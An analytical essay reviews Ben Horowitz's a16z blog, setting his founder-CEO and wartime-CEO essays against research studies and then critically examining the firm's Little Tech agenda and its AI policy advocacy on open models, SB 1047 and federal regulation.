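# Ben Horowitz's a16z blog: from startup management essays to AI policy advocacy

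## The blog and its management essays

Ben Horowitz is an American technology executive who became a venture capitalist. In 2009 he and Marc Andreessen founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that raises money from investors and buys stakes in young technology companies. He has published essays on the firm's website and on his own blog since 2010. The early ones are about running a startup. Since December 2023 he has also used the blog to argue for a political programme on startups and, increasingly, AI regulation.

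The essays draw heavily on Horowitz's own career. According to a16z's *More About Ben*, he joined the browser company Netscape in 1995 and ran several of its product divisions. He then co-founded and led Loudcloud, later called Opsware, which he and his colleagues sold to Hewlett-Packard for $1.6 billion in 2007. In Sequoia Capital's *Ben Horowitz On What Makes a Great Founder*, which a16z posted in March 2026, he recalled that Loudcloud went public when it was 18 months old and that he did not feel he knew how to do his job until about four years in. His interviewer was Brian Halligan, a former chief executive who now works at Sequoia, a rival venture firm.

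One of the first posts, *Notes on Leadership* (2010), appeared on the technology news site TechCrunch. Horowitz soon began opening many of his posts with a few lines of rap, by artists such as Rakim and Kanye West, followed by blunt advice and an account of how he learned it. His bestselling book *The Hard Thing About Hard Things* (2014) drew on the same material, and he later wrote a second book, on company culture. His later output is mostly podcast episodes, many of them with Andreessen, along with announcements of new funds and a few policy essays such as "The Little Tech Agenda", which defends startups. The firm also entered electoral politics during this later period.

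### The case for founding chief executives

In *Why We Prefer Founding CEOs*, Horowitz (2010) rejected the expectation, common among investors at the time, that a founder would hand over to an experienced manager once the company had a product that customers clearly wanted. He called the preference for founders the most controversial part of a16z's strategy, and defended it on grounds beyond loyalty to the people who had the idea.

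Horowitz bases this argument on what he calls product cycles. A technology company starts with a better way of doing something. Eventually someone finds an even better way, and a company that has stopped innovating by then will die. So a chief executive must both get the most out of the current product and find the next one. Horowitz holds that professional managers are good at the first and poor at the second, while founders are the reverse. He thinks it is easier to teach a founder to manage than to teach a manager to invent, because a truly new idea looks stupid to most people at the time.

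He argues that founders can back such ideas partly because they know the company so well. A founder remembers why the company hired each person, what the early customers complained about and which parts of the code are weak. An outsider can hardly rebuild that knowledge, and without it a thoughtful person will not bet the company on a new direction. Founders also have what he calls the moral authority to throw out the company's basic assumptions, because they made them. He contrasts the record industry's hired executives, who clung to their control of distribution when the internet arrived, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who moved from mailing DVDs to streaming. Founders are also committed for the long term, whereas a hired executive with annual bonuses and four-year stock options loses money this year by investing in something that pays off much later.

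The mechanism is plausible, and the pay argument is close to textbook economics. The record industry example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Horowitz has no founder-run record company to compare with the others. He says only that the founders would likely have dropped the old assumptions.

As evidence, Horowitz lists 24 great technology companies and the people who led them, from Acer and Adobe to Sun and VMware. He puts an asterisk beside two names because neither man was technically a founder. Andy Grove was Intel's third employee, and Thomas Watson Sr. joined the company that he later renamed IBM. Horowitz also cites a Wharton business school analysis of nearly 50 technology companies that had recently reached an exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market listing. In that analysis, founding chief executives needed less money and time than professional ones, and their companies had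 higher exit prices and returns for investors. He acknowledges two exceptions. Eric Schmidt succeeded at Google by sharing power with its founders, and John Morgridge took Cisco from $5 million to $1 billion in revenue without similar help from founders.

His list of winners leaves out the losers, so it isn't the "one-sided and overwhelming" evidence he calls it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 startups keep their founder in charge and 1% of them succeed, while the other 50 replace the founder and 2% succeed. That makes 9.5 founder-led winners and one other. About 90% of the winners are founder-led, even though replacing the founder doubled a startup's chance of success. The Wharton sample includes more ordinary companies, but it too covers only those that reached an exit. Also, boards tend to replace founders when things are going badly, so a professional who takes over a struggling company and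 sells it cheaply will look like a bad chief executive even if the founder would have done worse.

### Studies of replacement

To get around this, a researcher needs founders who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) used changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Where a state weakened these agreements, experienced executives could move more freely, investors had more candidates, and founders became more likely to lose their jobs. The reverse happened where a state strengthened them.

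In a summary for a Harvard law forum, Ewens and Marx (2017) describe a sample of 11,929 venture-backed companies, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. In a plain comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse, which matches Horowitz's result. But when they looked only at replacements caused by the legal changes, they found that replacing a founder raised the chance of a stock-market listing or an attractive sale. The effect was stronger for founders in top executive posts and appears to have been larger when the replaced founder left altogether.

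This is the most direct test of the 2010 essay, since a16z invests in this kind of company. But it depends on the assumption that non-compete laws affect a startup's success only through the replacement of founders. Looser rules also make it easier to hire engineers and salespeople, which could help a startup whoever runs it. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Ewens advises and invests in Correlation Ventures, the venture firm that supplied the data, and the finding reflects well on venture capitalists. Horowitz's firm competes for founders, who will like an investor that promises to keep them in charge. A separate working paper, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), supports Ewens and Marx's finding. It found that replacements led by prominent investors produced large improvements, and that the successors were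 disproportionately outsiders who had run a startup before.

The 15% figure also allows a rough check on Horowitz's list. If the two starred names are not counted as founders and his two exceptions are added to the total, founders led 22 of 26 companies, or 85%. That is the expected share if 15% of companies had replaced their founders and doing so made no difference. But the result depends heavily on the base rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, roughly 40% of founders leave before their startups go public, and against that figure 85% would look like a real advantage for founders. Because the two sources count different things and Horowitz picked his companies by hand, the list can't show whether replacing founders makes a difference.

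Two other studies cover companies further from a16z's business. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) draws on interviews with plant managers at about 13,400 manufacturing firms in 32 countries, mostly with between 50 and 5,000 employees. Interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices for monitoring work, setting targets, and rewarding and promoting people. Firms owned and run by a founder averaged 2.52, compared with 2.95 for the rest. About a third of the gap remained after the researchers compared firms in the same country and industry and adjusted for size, age and the education of the workforce. The founder-run firms were also about 9.4% less productive. Scores rose at the 167 firms that stopped being founder-run between interviews, and rose most where the founder stayed on as the main owner and let an outsider manage.

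These are correlations, as Bennett and colleagues point out, and the firms are well past their early stages. The study measured monitoring, targets and promotion, which are how a company gets the most out of an existing product. Horowitz already agrees that founders start out bad at this half of the job. The findings mainly count against his claim that founders can easily learn it. Many of these founders had had years to do so, and managers at founder-run firms tended to overrate how well managed their firms were.

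Chen and Thompson (2012), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, followed 4,172 Danish startups, each founded by one person in 1999 or 2000. Almost none had venture money, and only 18% counted as high-tech. In about 12% of them, the founder gave up management but kept ownership, most often at the worst and best performers. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. Chen and Thompson explain this pattern as a mismatch between the person and the business. A founder with a very good idea but limited management ability is worth replacing with a better manager. An able founder may also leave a middling business for a better use of their time, and a less able manager can then take over. On this account, who should run a startup depends on how well the manager's ability matches the quality of the idea.

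### What a startup loses with its founder

Strong evidence from a natural experiment also supports Horowitz's side. In *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021) used American administrative records to find about 25,000 startups in which a member of the founding team died before the age of 60. They paired each with a closely matched startup that had no such death. Relative to their matches, the affected startups' employment fell by roughly 16%, revenue by 35% and revenue per worker by 22%, and the losses persisted ten years later. Much of the loss came from startups that closed. Startups that stayed open lost less, about 10% of revenue and 5% of employment.

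Choi and colleagues define the founding team broadly, as everyone with earnings from the startup in its first year, and find that even an early employee's death harmed the company. A founder's death did about twice as much damage to employment and over four times as much to revenue. They attribute these losses to knowledge and relationships that exist only in the people who built the company, which is very close to Horowitz's point about comprehensive knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, the losses were larger in small teams and in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where personal relationships matter more.

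A study of 33,000 startups bears on the claim that founders are the ones who find new directions. J. Daniel Kim, who also worked on the 2021 paper, and Minjae Kim compared startups that had lost a founder to early death with similar ones that had not. Those that lost a founder were about 24% less likely to move to a new industry or location, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. Changing industry is a rough proxy for finding a new product cycle, and losing a founder with deep experience in the original industry made a switch comparatively more likely. Still, the study is the best support available for the central idea of the 2010 essay, which Horowitz wrote well before this evidence existed. A founder's influence also doesn't seem to fade as the company grows. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a recent Census Bureau working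 paper, links founders' departures to higher employee turnover, more so in older and larger startups.

Losing a founder can do such harm even though replacing one helps, because the two literatures study different situations. Death strikes good and bad chief executives alike, without warning, and leaves nobody to hand over the work. Investors try to replace the founders who are struggling, and the replacements that Ewens and Marx isolate happened because a capable successor was available. The average founder can therefore be very valuable even if the founders whom investors chose to replace were, on balance, worth replacing. But the strong form of the rule, that a professional will almost never do as well, does not hold.

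Horowitz has one good reply, which is that his firm is looking for the next Amazon and a decent sale matters little to it. Ewens and Marx cite earlier work on over 22,000 venture-funded startups, of which 75% ended up worth nothing and 0.39% were worth $500 million or more at exit. Professionals may make a respectable outcome more likely and an enormous one less likely. None of these studies supports that possibility or rules it out.

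Horowitz responded to founders' failures in *Why Founders Fail* (2013), after readers kept writing to ask whether he would revise the earlier post, which he declined to do. He wrote that founders fail because they never really wanted the job, because the board panics and removes them too early, or because of what he calls the product CEO paradox. In this paradox, a founder who has shaped every detail of the product becomes a bottleneck as the company grows, which happened at his friend's company at around 500 employees. The founder delegates, as everyone advises, but then the product loses focus and a superb product person becomes a mediocre general manager.

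His remedy is to narrow the founder's involvement and make it formal, through written direction, regular product reviews and no casual orders in the hallway. This advice is specific and probably the most practical in these essays, but it does less to defend the 2010 thesis. If founders who fail didn't want the job enough, and boards that dismiss founders do so out of panic, few failures could count against the rule.

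### Peacetime and wartime

The blog's best-known idea dates from April 2011, when Larry Page, a founder of Google, took over from Schmidt as its chief executive. In *Peacetime CEO/Wartime CEO*, Horowitz (2011) read the change as a sign that Google was preparing for war. He defines a company as at peace when it has a large advantage over its competitors in its core market and that market is growing. A company is at war when it is fending off an imminent threat to its existence, such as a competitor, a change in the economy or a broken supply chain.

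The two conditions call for opposite styles of management. In peacetime a leader expands an existing opportunity by encouraging many people to try many things. Google, in its dominant years, allowed and even required its staff to spend 20% of their time on their own projects. In wartime the company usually has one chance left and everyone must follow the plan. Horowitz's wartime example is Intel in the mid-1980s, when Japanese manufacturers threatened to bankrupt it and Grove took the company out of memory chips, a business that employed 80% of its people. A peacetime chief executive avoids conflict and tolerates departures from the plan, while a wartime one shouts, swears on purpose and tolerates no disagreement. By his own count, Horowitz was a peacetime chief executive for about nine months and then a wartime one for seven years. He complains that nearly all management books describe peacetime,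 because consultants write them about companies that are doing well.

That complaint seems right, and the essay is useful mainly for saying that good practice depends on circumstances. Grove, however, is an awkward hero for someone who prefers founders. He was one of the two starred names on the list, yet by giving up memory chips he threw out the assumption on which Intel rested, which Horowitz says professionals lack the authority to do. One could answer that Grove, as the third employee, was close enough to a founder. Choi and colleagues' results on early employees would support that, but it would blur the line between founders and professionals.

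In extreme cases, a chief executive can tell whether the company is at peace or at war before knowing the outcome. Apple was weeks from bankruptcy when Steve Jobs returned, and anyone with access to the accounts could have seen it. Less extreme cases, such as Google's, are harder to judge. Horowitz describes Google as still dominant in search but behind in social networking. By his definitions, that is peace in the core market and, at most, a threat elsewhere, yet he says the company is moving into war. Google later closed its social network to consumers and continued to prosper, so the threat was evidently not to its existence. Horowitz also made no forecast that events could contradict, because he wrote that Google's success would depend on how good a wartime leader Page turned out to be.

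A startup that has never led a market fits even less well. Take one with a year's cash, a handful of customers and several similar rivals. It has no large advantage, so it is not at peace. It could fail within a year, so perhaps it is at war, but by that standard nearly every young startup is always at war, and the distinction is no use to its founder. The prescriptions don't fit either, because wartime discipline requires a known target. A startup without a product that people want is still looking for its target, and needs the broad experimenting that Horowitz assigns to peacetime. The scheme suits companies that once had a strong position and might lose it, such as Intel, Apple and Cisco, and he takes most of his examples from companies like these.

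### The Struggle, and what he holds now

"The Struggle", a 2012 post that Horowitz reprinted in his 2014 book, describes how it feels to run a company that is going wrong, including the sleeplessness, the self-doubt and the sense of having misled the people one hired. It offers a little advice, chiefly to share the burden and keep looking for a move, but mostly it tells founders that the misery is normal. He had touched on the subject in the essay on founding chief executives, where he calls learning the job "a miserable, debilitating experience" and admits to constant mistakes that a more experienced person would have avoided. No study could test this kind of writing, and it doesn't need one. But it is risky to read the post as advice to persevere, because Horowitz's own company sold for $1.6 billion, and founders who struggled just as hard and lost everything seldom get to publish what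 they learned.

In the March 2026 interview, Horowitz still starts from the founder's state of mind. He told Halligan that founders make damaging mistakes, feel terrible and lose confidence, and then go wrong in one of two ways. Some defer to the experienced people they have hired until they are more or less taking a poll. Others put off decisions, such as firing a sales chief who plainly isn't working out. He thinks even good founders have to grow into the job. Mark Zuckerberg left about half of Facebook to his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, for a time while his confidence grew, and Elon Musk lost an early job as chief executive.

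Horowitz now disagrees with some other supporters of founder-led companies about "founder mode", a phrase from an essay by the investor Paul Graham that means founders taking back direct control from their managers. He thinks this was a needed correction but that people now overdo it by refusing to hire anyone senior. He says a company that needs a worldwide sales force should hire someone with experience, and the founder should learn enough about the job to manage that person. This view is easier to reconcile with the research than his 2010 essay was, because it keeps the founder's knowledge and adds the professional's skills.

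Horowitz's favourite example is Okta, a software company that both a16z and Sequoia had backed. Its chief executive, a founder, was choosing between two candidates for head of sales and wanted the one who was enthusiastic about the company. Horowitz had called people he trusted about both and preferred the other, who had been sceptical and had asked to speak to customers first. He told the founder flatly that he was wrong and that a bad choice would end the company. The founder gave way, and Horowitz believes Okta would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

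## "Little Tech": the argument for defending startups

Horowitz's management essays deal mostly with dangers a founder can do something about, such as a bad sales chief. In July 2024, he and Andreessen declared that government policy was now the greatest danger to startups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) defines Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to the established companies known as Big Tech. Andreessen and Horowitz promise to defend Little Tech with all their firm's resources and to judge politicians only on whether they support it.

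Andreessen and Horowitz argue that the United States led the twentieth century because of its technology, economy and military, each of which strengthens the other two. In their view, startups lead American technology, but a startup that becomes dominant tries to use the government to keep out the next one, and when it succeeds, the economy stagnates. They think slow productivity growth already shows this. They add that the government has become far more hostile to startups, and that someone has to defend startups in Washington because they have little presence there.

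### Startups as the source of technology

The first step of the argument is broadly plausible. New technology makes the economy grow, growth pays for research and weapons, and a strong military protects both the technology and the economy. Andreessen and Horowitz exaggerate some of the history, for instance by crediting victory in both world wars to American military might, but their argument depends little on those exaggerations.

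The argument relies more on the claim that startups have always been the "vanguard" of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. Andreessen and Horowitz acknowledge that universities, corporate laboratories and government research money also played key roles, and their own careers show how important these can be. Andreessen helped write an early web browser at a publicly funded computing centre before he co-founded Netscape. The firm's largest holding, the data company Databricks, also began in a university. According to Not Boring's *a16z*, a newsletter essay by a writer who declares close ties to the firm, the founders of Databricks were Berkeley researchers who had given their software away and found that barely anyone used it. When they asked Horowitz for $200,000, he offered $10 million.

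In both cases a university produced the invention and a startup got it to millions of users or large customers. That work is valuable, and big companies often do it badly. But this reliance on university research means a cut in research funding could hurt startups as much as a bad regulation, and none of the agenda's six proposals concerns research funding.

### Capture and productivity

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the established companies they were meant to restrain. For example, several American states forbid carmakers to sell directly to the public, which protects car dealers and has obstructed Tesla. Andreessen and Horowitz make the much broader claim that capture has produced government-enforced monopolies and cartels in market after market. They name no such market in that passage, though they later call high prices in health care, education and housing "sure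 signs" of capture.

High prices have other causes too. A nurse or a teacher can't serve many more people per hour than they could a few decades ago, but their wages have to keep up with those in industries that have become more efficient, so their services get more expensive even without regulatory capture. In housing, the rules that limit building mostly protect nearby homeowners, and large companies play a much smaller part.

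The claim about productivity is easier to check. Andreessen and Horowitz write that productivity growth, after 50 years of computers and the internet, is lower than it was before the 1970s. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for output per hour worked outside farming confirm this. The recent figures are in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the older ones in *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*.

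| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973 to 1979 | 1.2% | 58 |
| 1979 to 1990 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 1990 to 1995 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995 to 2000 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 2000 to 2005 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 2005 to 2008 | 1.7% | 41 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2% | 32 |

Even after the recent recovery, productivity growth remains below the pace of the post-war decades. Andreessen and Horowitz describe productivity growth as the rate at which technology improves. Multifactor productivity fits that description better because it excludes gains from giving workers more equipment or from a more skilled workforce. Their case looks stronger on this measure, which grew by 2.0% a year from 1960 to 1973 but 0.4% a year from 2005 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor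 productivity growth*.

The timing is a problem for their explanation, though. Productivity growth fell sharply around 1973, recovered in the late 1990s and slowed again after 2005. If capture were the main cause, it would have had to take hold suddenly, ease for a decade and then return, and Andreessen and Horowitz offer no evidence that it did. Output per hour also rose by 3.2% in 2024, the year they described a government at war with startups. That is only weak evidence against their explanation, because it is a single year and policy takes a long time to affect productivity.

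Economists have many other explanations. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists weaker innovation, the after-effects of the 2008 financial crisis, an ageing population, statistics that miss the value of free online services, and barriers to competition. It concludes that several causes probably combined. It also notes that productivity growth has slowed around the world, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But it reports that more competition generally raises productivity, so the mechanism Andreessen and Horowitz describe is sound, although nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the slowdown.

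### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can hurt startups comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on personal data that the European Union adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Much of the cost of complying is fixed. If lawyers and new systems cost $200,000, the expense is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, but it takes up a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $1 million a year.

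Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law. According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, they used two commercial databases of deals, covering more than two years before the law's adoption and almost a year after it took effect. After the law took effect, European startups raised less money in fewer deals, relative to startups elsewhere. The drop was largest for newer companies, those that work with data and those that sell to consumers. Investment changed much less between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew about the law but did not yet have to obey it.

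The size of the drop is less certain. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a summary by the think tank ITIF, reported that an early version of the study found 18% fewer deals and over 50% less money. When the final version appeared, *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, put the fall in investment at 36%.

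A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU once the law applied, and that investors moved towards startups closer to home. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans also became less likely to lead a deal or to invest alone.

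This loss of investment was real, and it fell hardest on the companies that Andreessen and Horowitz want to defend. But comparing regions can exaggerate it. If an investor moves $10 million from a German startup to an American one, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $20 million. The studies also measure only investment. Some startups made their money from personal data that people had not knowingly given them, and if those companies shrank, the law had its intended effect.

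The GDPR is not an example of regulatory capture, since large technology companies lobbied against much of it. A law can burden small companies more than large ones even if nobody intended it to. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as some AI laws do with thresholds for revenue or training compute.

Governments can also help new companies by restraining established ones, as a16z's founders saw firsthand. In 1998 the US government sued Microsoft, partly over its campaign against the browser made by Netscape, where both men worked. By the time the courts found that Microsoft had broken the law, Netscape had sold itself to AOL. Some people think the case left Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, though this is hard to know. The Congressional Research Service includes antitrust among the policies that can increase competition and productivity, but none of the agenda's proposals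 would strengthen antitrust policy.

### Six complaints and six proposals

Andreessen and Horowitz make six complaints about the American government of 2024:

- Agencies use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hold back new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies are beginning to do the same to AI.
- Agencies press banks to cut off startups and founders they disapprove of.
- Agencies stop big companies from buying startups.
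- The government favours large established suppliers when it buys defence and intelligence technology.
- The government has proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets that the owner hasn't sold.

They give no figures for any of these, and the only example is blockchain. The complaint about defence purchasing is easy to believe, since SpaceX had to sue the US Air Force in 2014 for the chance to compete for satellite launches. The tax complaint is overstated. Andreessen and Horowitz write that the tax would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital, but the Biden administration's proposal applied only to people worth more than $100 million. They do have a point about founders whose wealth is in shares they can't easily sell.

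They propose removing the rules that protect established companies in health care, education and housing; rebuilding American manufacturing around automation and AI; having new companies supply the military; making nuclear power easier to build; admitting more skilled immigrants; and having the whole government promote American technology companies abroad, against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". Several of these proposals call for more government activity, and the last would probably help Google and Microsoft as much as any startup.

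### Who counts as little

The definition of Little Tech has no limit on size or age, which is a problem because SpaceX and Tesla, the modern examples of greatness that starts in a garage, are giants. Tesla is the world's most valuable carmaker. SpaceX was a challenger when it sued the Air Force, but it now dominates the launch business. Andreessen and Horowitz write that dominant companies start as startups and then try to lock in their gains. By that account, SpaceX is now a company to watch for signs of capture.

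Databricks is a harder case. It has never listed on the stock market, so many people would still call it a startup, yet investors recently valued it at $134 billion. Waymo, the self-driving car company, is harder still, because the firm has a stake in it but its main owner is Alphabet, Google's parent company. The definition could still work if a company counts as little when it is challenging a stronger one in its own market. This would cover Databricks in some of its markets and the early SpaceX. Andreessen and Horowitz never mention that, under this definition, companies would outgrow Little Tech, and a firm defending Little Tech should then stop defending them.

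Andreessen and Horowitz want big companies to be free to buy startups, which seems odd given that they also write that big companies try to strangle them. The best answer is that investors fund startups partly because they might sell them. If regulators blocked these sales, fewer people would fund new companies. Not Boring gives an example from a16z's first fund, which joined other investors in buying the internet-calling company Skype for $2.7 billion in 2009. Microsoft bought it less than two years later for $8.5 billion.

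Suppose three startups compete with Google and Google buys one of them. That startup's founders and investors are delighted, but the other two startups now face a stronger Google and might well have wanted regulators to stop the deal. The Little Tech agenda supports the startup that sold, even though the other two are also Little Tech.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, calls the agenda a venture capitalist's wish list in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). In his account, the firm wants the government to leave cryptocurrency and AI alone because it has invested in both. It also wants government contracts for its companies and low taxes on its gains. It opposes Big Tech when Big Tech competes with its startups, but is happy for Big Tech to buy them, since a sale turns shares into cash. Karpf also wonders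 why these investors began to worry about decades of slow productivity growth only when regulators became a problem for them.

Karpf adds that some of what the firm calls hostility is ordinary law enforcement. He cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had warned AI companies against false claims about their products and rebuked several for making them. A startup that deceives its customers will also see the government as hostile. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) gives examples from the firm's investments. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z and uses racks of real phones to run fake social media accounts that advertise products. Johnston chose 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, so the survey can't show how common such companies are, but these would clearly gain from weak rules.

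Karpf's account of Andreessen and Horowitz's motives doesn't refute their agenda, because people can be right about policies that benefit them. Most people who lobby have something at stake, and Andreessen and Horowitz say openly whom they are defending. If the GDPR drove investment away from young companies, it did so even if that fact helps venture capitalists make their case. Skilled immigrants would also start many companies that a16z doesn't own any part of. Karpf is therefore wrong to write that the agenda has nothing to do with innovation.

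His objection shows where readers should be careful. Investors and startups mostly want the same things, and the agenda is most suspect where they don't, most clearly in its complaint about acquisitions. Its unsupported complaints also deserve suspicion, because readers have only the authors' word for them. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, adds that Andreessen sat for years on the board of Meta, Facebook's owner, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to little tech.

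### From startups to the nation

By 2026 Horowitz was making the case differently. In January a16z announced that it had raised over $15 billion, which it said was more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) explains the purpose of the money without mentioning Little Tech. He argues that the best thing a society can do for people is to give them a chance, and that America does this better than any other country. He therefore considers it vital for humanity that America "wins" in technology. If it doesn't, he expects America to lose economically, militarily and culturally, and the rest of the world to lose too. He describes intense competition with China and writes that a16z is partly responsible for the fate of new American technology.

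The 2024 agenda already mentioned China, in half a sentence near the end. Putting the contest between nations first changes the argument. Google and Microsoft are opponents if the aim is to protect challengers from dominant companies, but they are among America's greatest strengths if the aim is to beat China. A policy that weakened them could then be a mistake even if it helped many startups. Horowitz doesn't discuss this conflict. He also moves quickly from America's record of giving people a chance to the much larger claim that everyone loses if another country leads in technology.

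Two later posts keep the national theme but don't name China. In June, when Andreessen Horowitz announced new international work, Horowitz described its mission as helping "not just founders, but America and her allies". The firm had recently announced a Tokyo office. It hired Anne Neuberger, a former national security official, to lead its global affairs, and said it would seek partnerships with foreign governments' investment funds. In August Andreessen Horowitz launched the Machine Age Fund, with $1.1 billion for the chips, memory, data centres and robots that AI needs. Horowitz and four partners called this build-out a "social and national imperative" and argued that hardware suppliers are used to growing by at most 20% to 30% a year, while demand requires growth of 100% or more. A chip startup that takes on Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is Little Tech, so the fund is closer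 to the 2024 agenda than its language suggests.

a16z is itself now a large incumbent among venture capital firms. According to Not Boring, it manages over $90 billion and has stakes in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX. It raised more in 2025 than the next two venture firms combined. It took just over three months to raise its money, compared with 16 months for the average venture fund.

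There is a good argument that startups need a firm as large as a16z to lobby for them. A company with ten employees can't afford a lobbyist, and it has little reason to pay for one when its competitors would benefit equally from a better law. This fits the agenda's complaint that startups are absent from Washington. A firm with stakes in hundreds of companies can spread the cost among them.

But the firm's interests depend on where its money is invested, and most startups are a tiny part of that. Databricks alone made up 23% of the net value of a16z's holdings, by Not Boring's account, and $6.75 billion of the new $15 billion was for its growth funds, which back larger companies. The firm and a new startup will usually agree on rules with high fixed costs. They may disagree about a law that exempts small companies but not OpenAI, or about a government contract for which an unknown company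 is competing with SpaceX.

Horowitz's sales pitch creates another difficulty. He wrote in June that founders want power from their investor as well as advice, including contacts abroad, up to a country's president and its largest customers. In 2024, he and Andreessen had complained that incumbents win through this kind of influence over government. Startups that a16z has turned down may now have to compete against startups it has backed, which can use some of that influence.

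## Regulating use, not development, and the defence of open models

Horowitz and his colleagues base their view of what an AI law should contain on one rule, that the government should regulate what people do with AI and not how companies build it.

The AI model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the numbers. Most leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. People often call these models open source, though many of the developers don't release their training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws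 use it to define which models they cover.

### From a blog post to a federal proposal

Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, wrote that AI should have to obey society's laws "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D, and other misguided ideas". This was one bullet point in a short post announcing that a16z would support candidates. He cited two precedents, arguing that internet regulation in the 1990s let an industry grow while protecting consumers, whereas the rules on nuclear power killed an industry and made climate change worse.

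The mention of FLOPs was topical because six weeks earlier President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In November 2023 Horowitz and Andreessen signed an open letter to Biden, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and others. They argued that the order's definitions would cover small companies. They also falsely told Biden that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody can fully explain why a model gives the answers it does. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the letter, later said that he hadn't proofread it, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, admitted the error. The error was serious because the signatories had used the claim to vouch for open models.

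In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The order did not restrict any open model. It noted both benefits and security risks and called for a study. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), Horowitz's colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault report that the Commerce Department agency in charge of the study recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

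Horowitz's colleagues also wrote most of the detailed arguments. In August 2024 Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor, build in a way to shut the model down, and describe its risks under penalty of perjury. a16z (2024) objected to nearly all of this and argued that American technology companies had succeeded because they could research and publish freely before selling a product. Legislators dropped the perjury provision later that month and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

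*AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by Horowitz, Andreessen and Microsoft's two most senior leaders, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. They asked for regulation that focuses on "the application and misuse of technology", protects open-source models, and goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Less than a year earlier, Horowitz had written that Big Tech's interests were often at odds with a good technological future. Microsoft's support suggests that this approach suits large developers as well as startups.

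In March 2025 Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, compared models to computers. No law dictates how to build a computer, they wrote, but the law does forbid people to hurt someone with one. (This is nearly right. American rules do limit the radio interference a computer may give off, and its maker has to check that before selling it.)

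The firm's position had softened a little by December 2025. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* covered its nine-part proposal to Congress a week after President Trump signed an order pressing states to drop their own AI rules. Most parts of a16z's proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, concern harmful use, children, infrastructure and research. But the firm also suggests that a federal office could test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control, which would mean examining the model itself rather than how people use it. The firm would also accept requiring developers of powerful models to publish "AI model facts", such as who built the model, when it came out and which languages it supports, though a reader could not tell from the facts it lists whether the model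 is dangerous.

### The White House meeting

Horowitz tells a story that helps explain why he talks about "regulating math". In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled telling a White House official in the Biden years that AI is mathematics at its core, so restricting models means outlawing some mathematics. By his account, the official replied "Yes, we can do that". The official added that the government had done the same to nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified. The reply shocked Horowitz, who didn't name the official.

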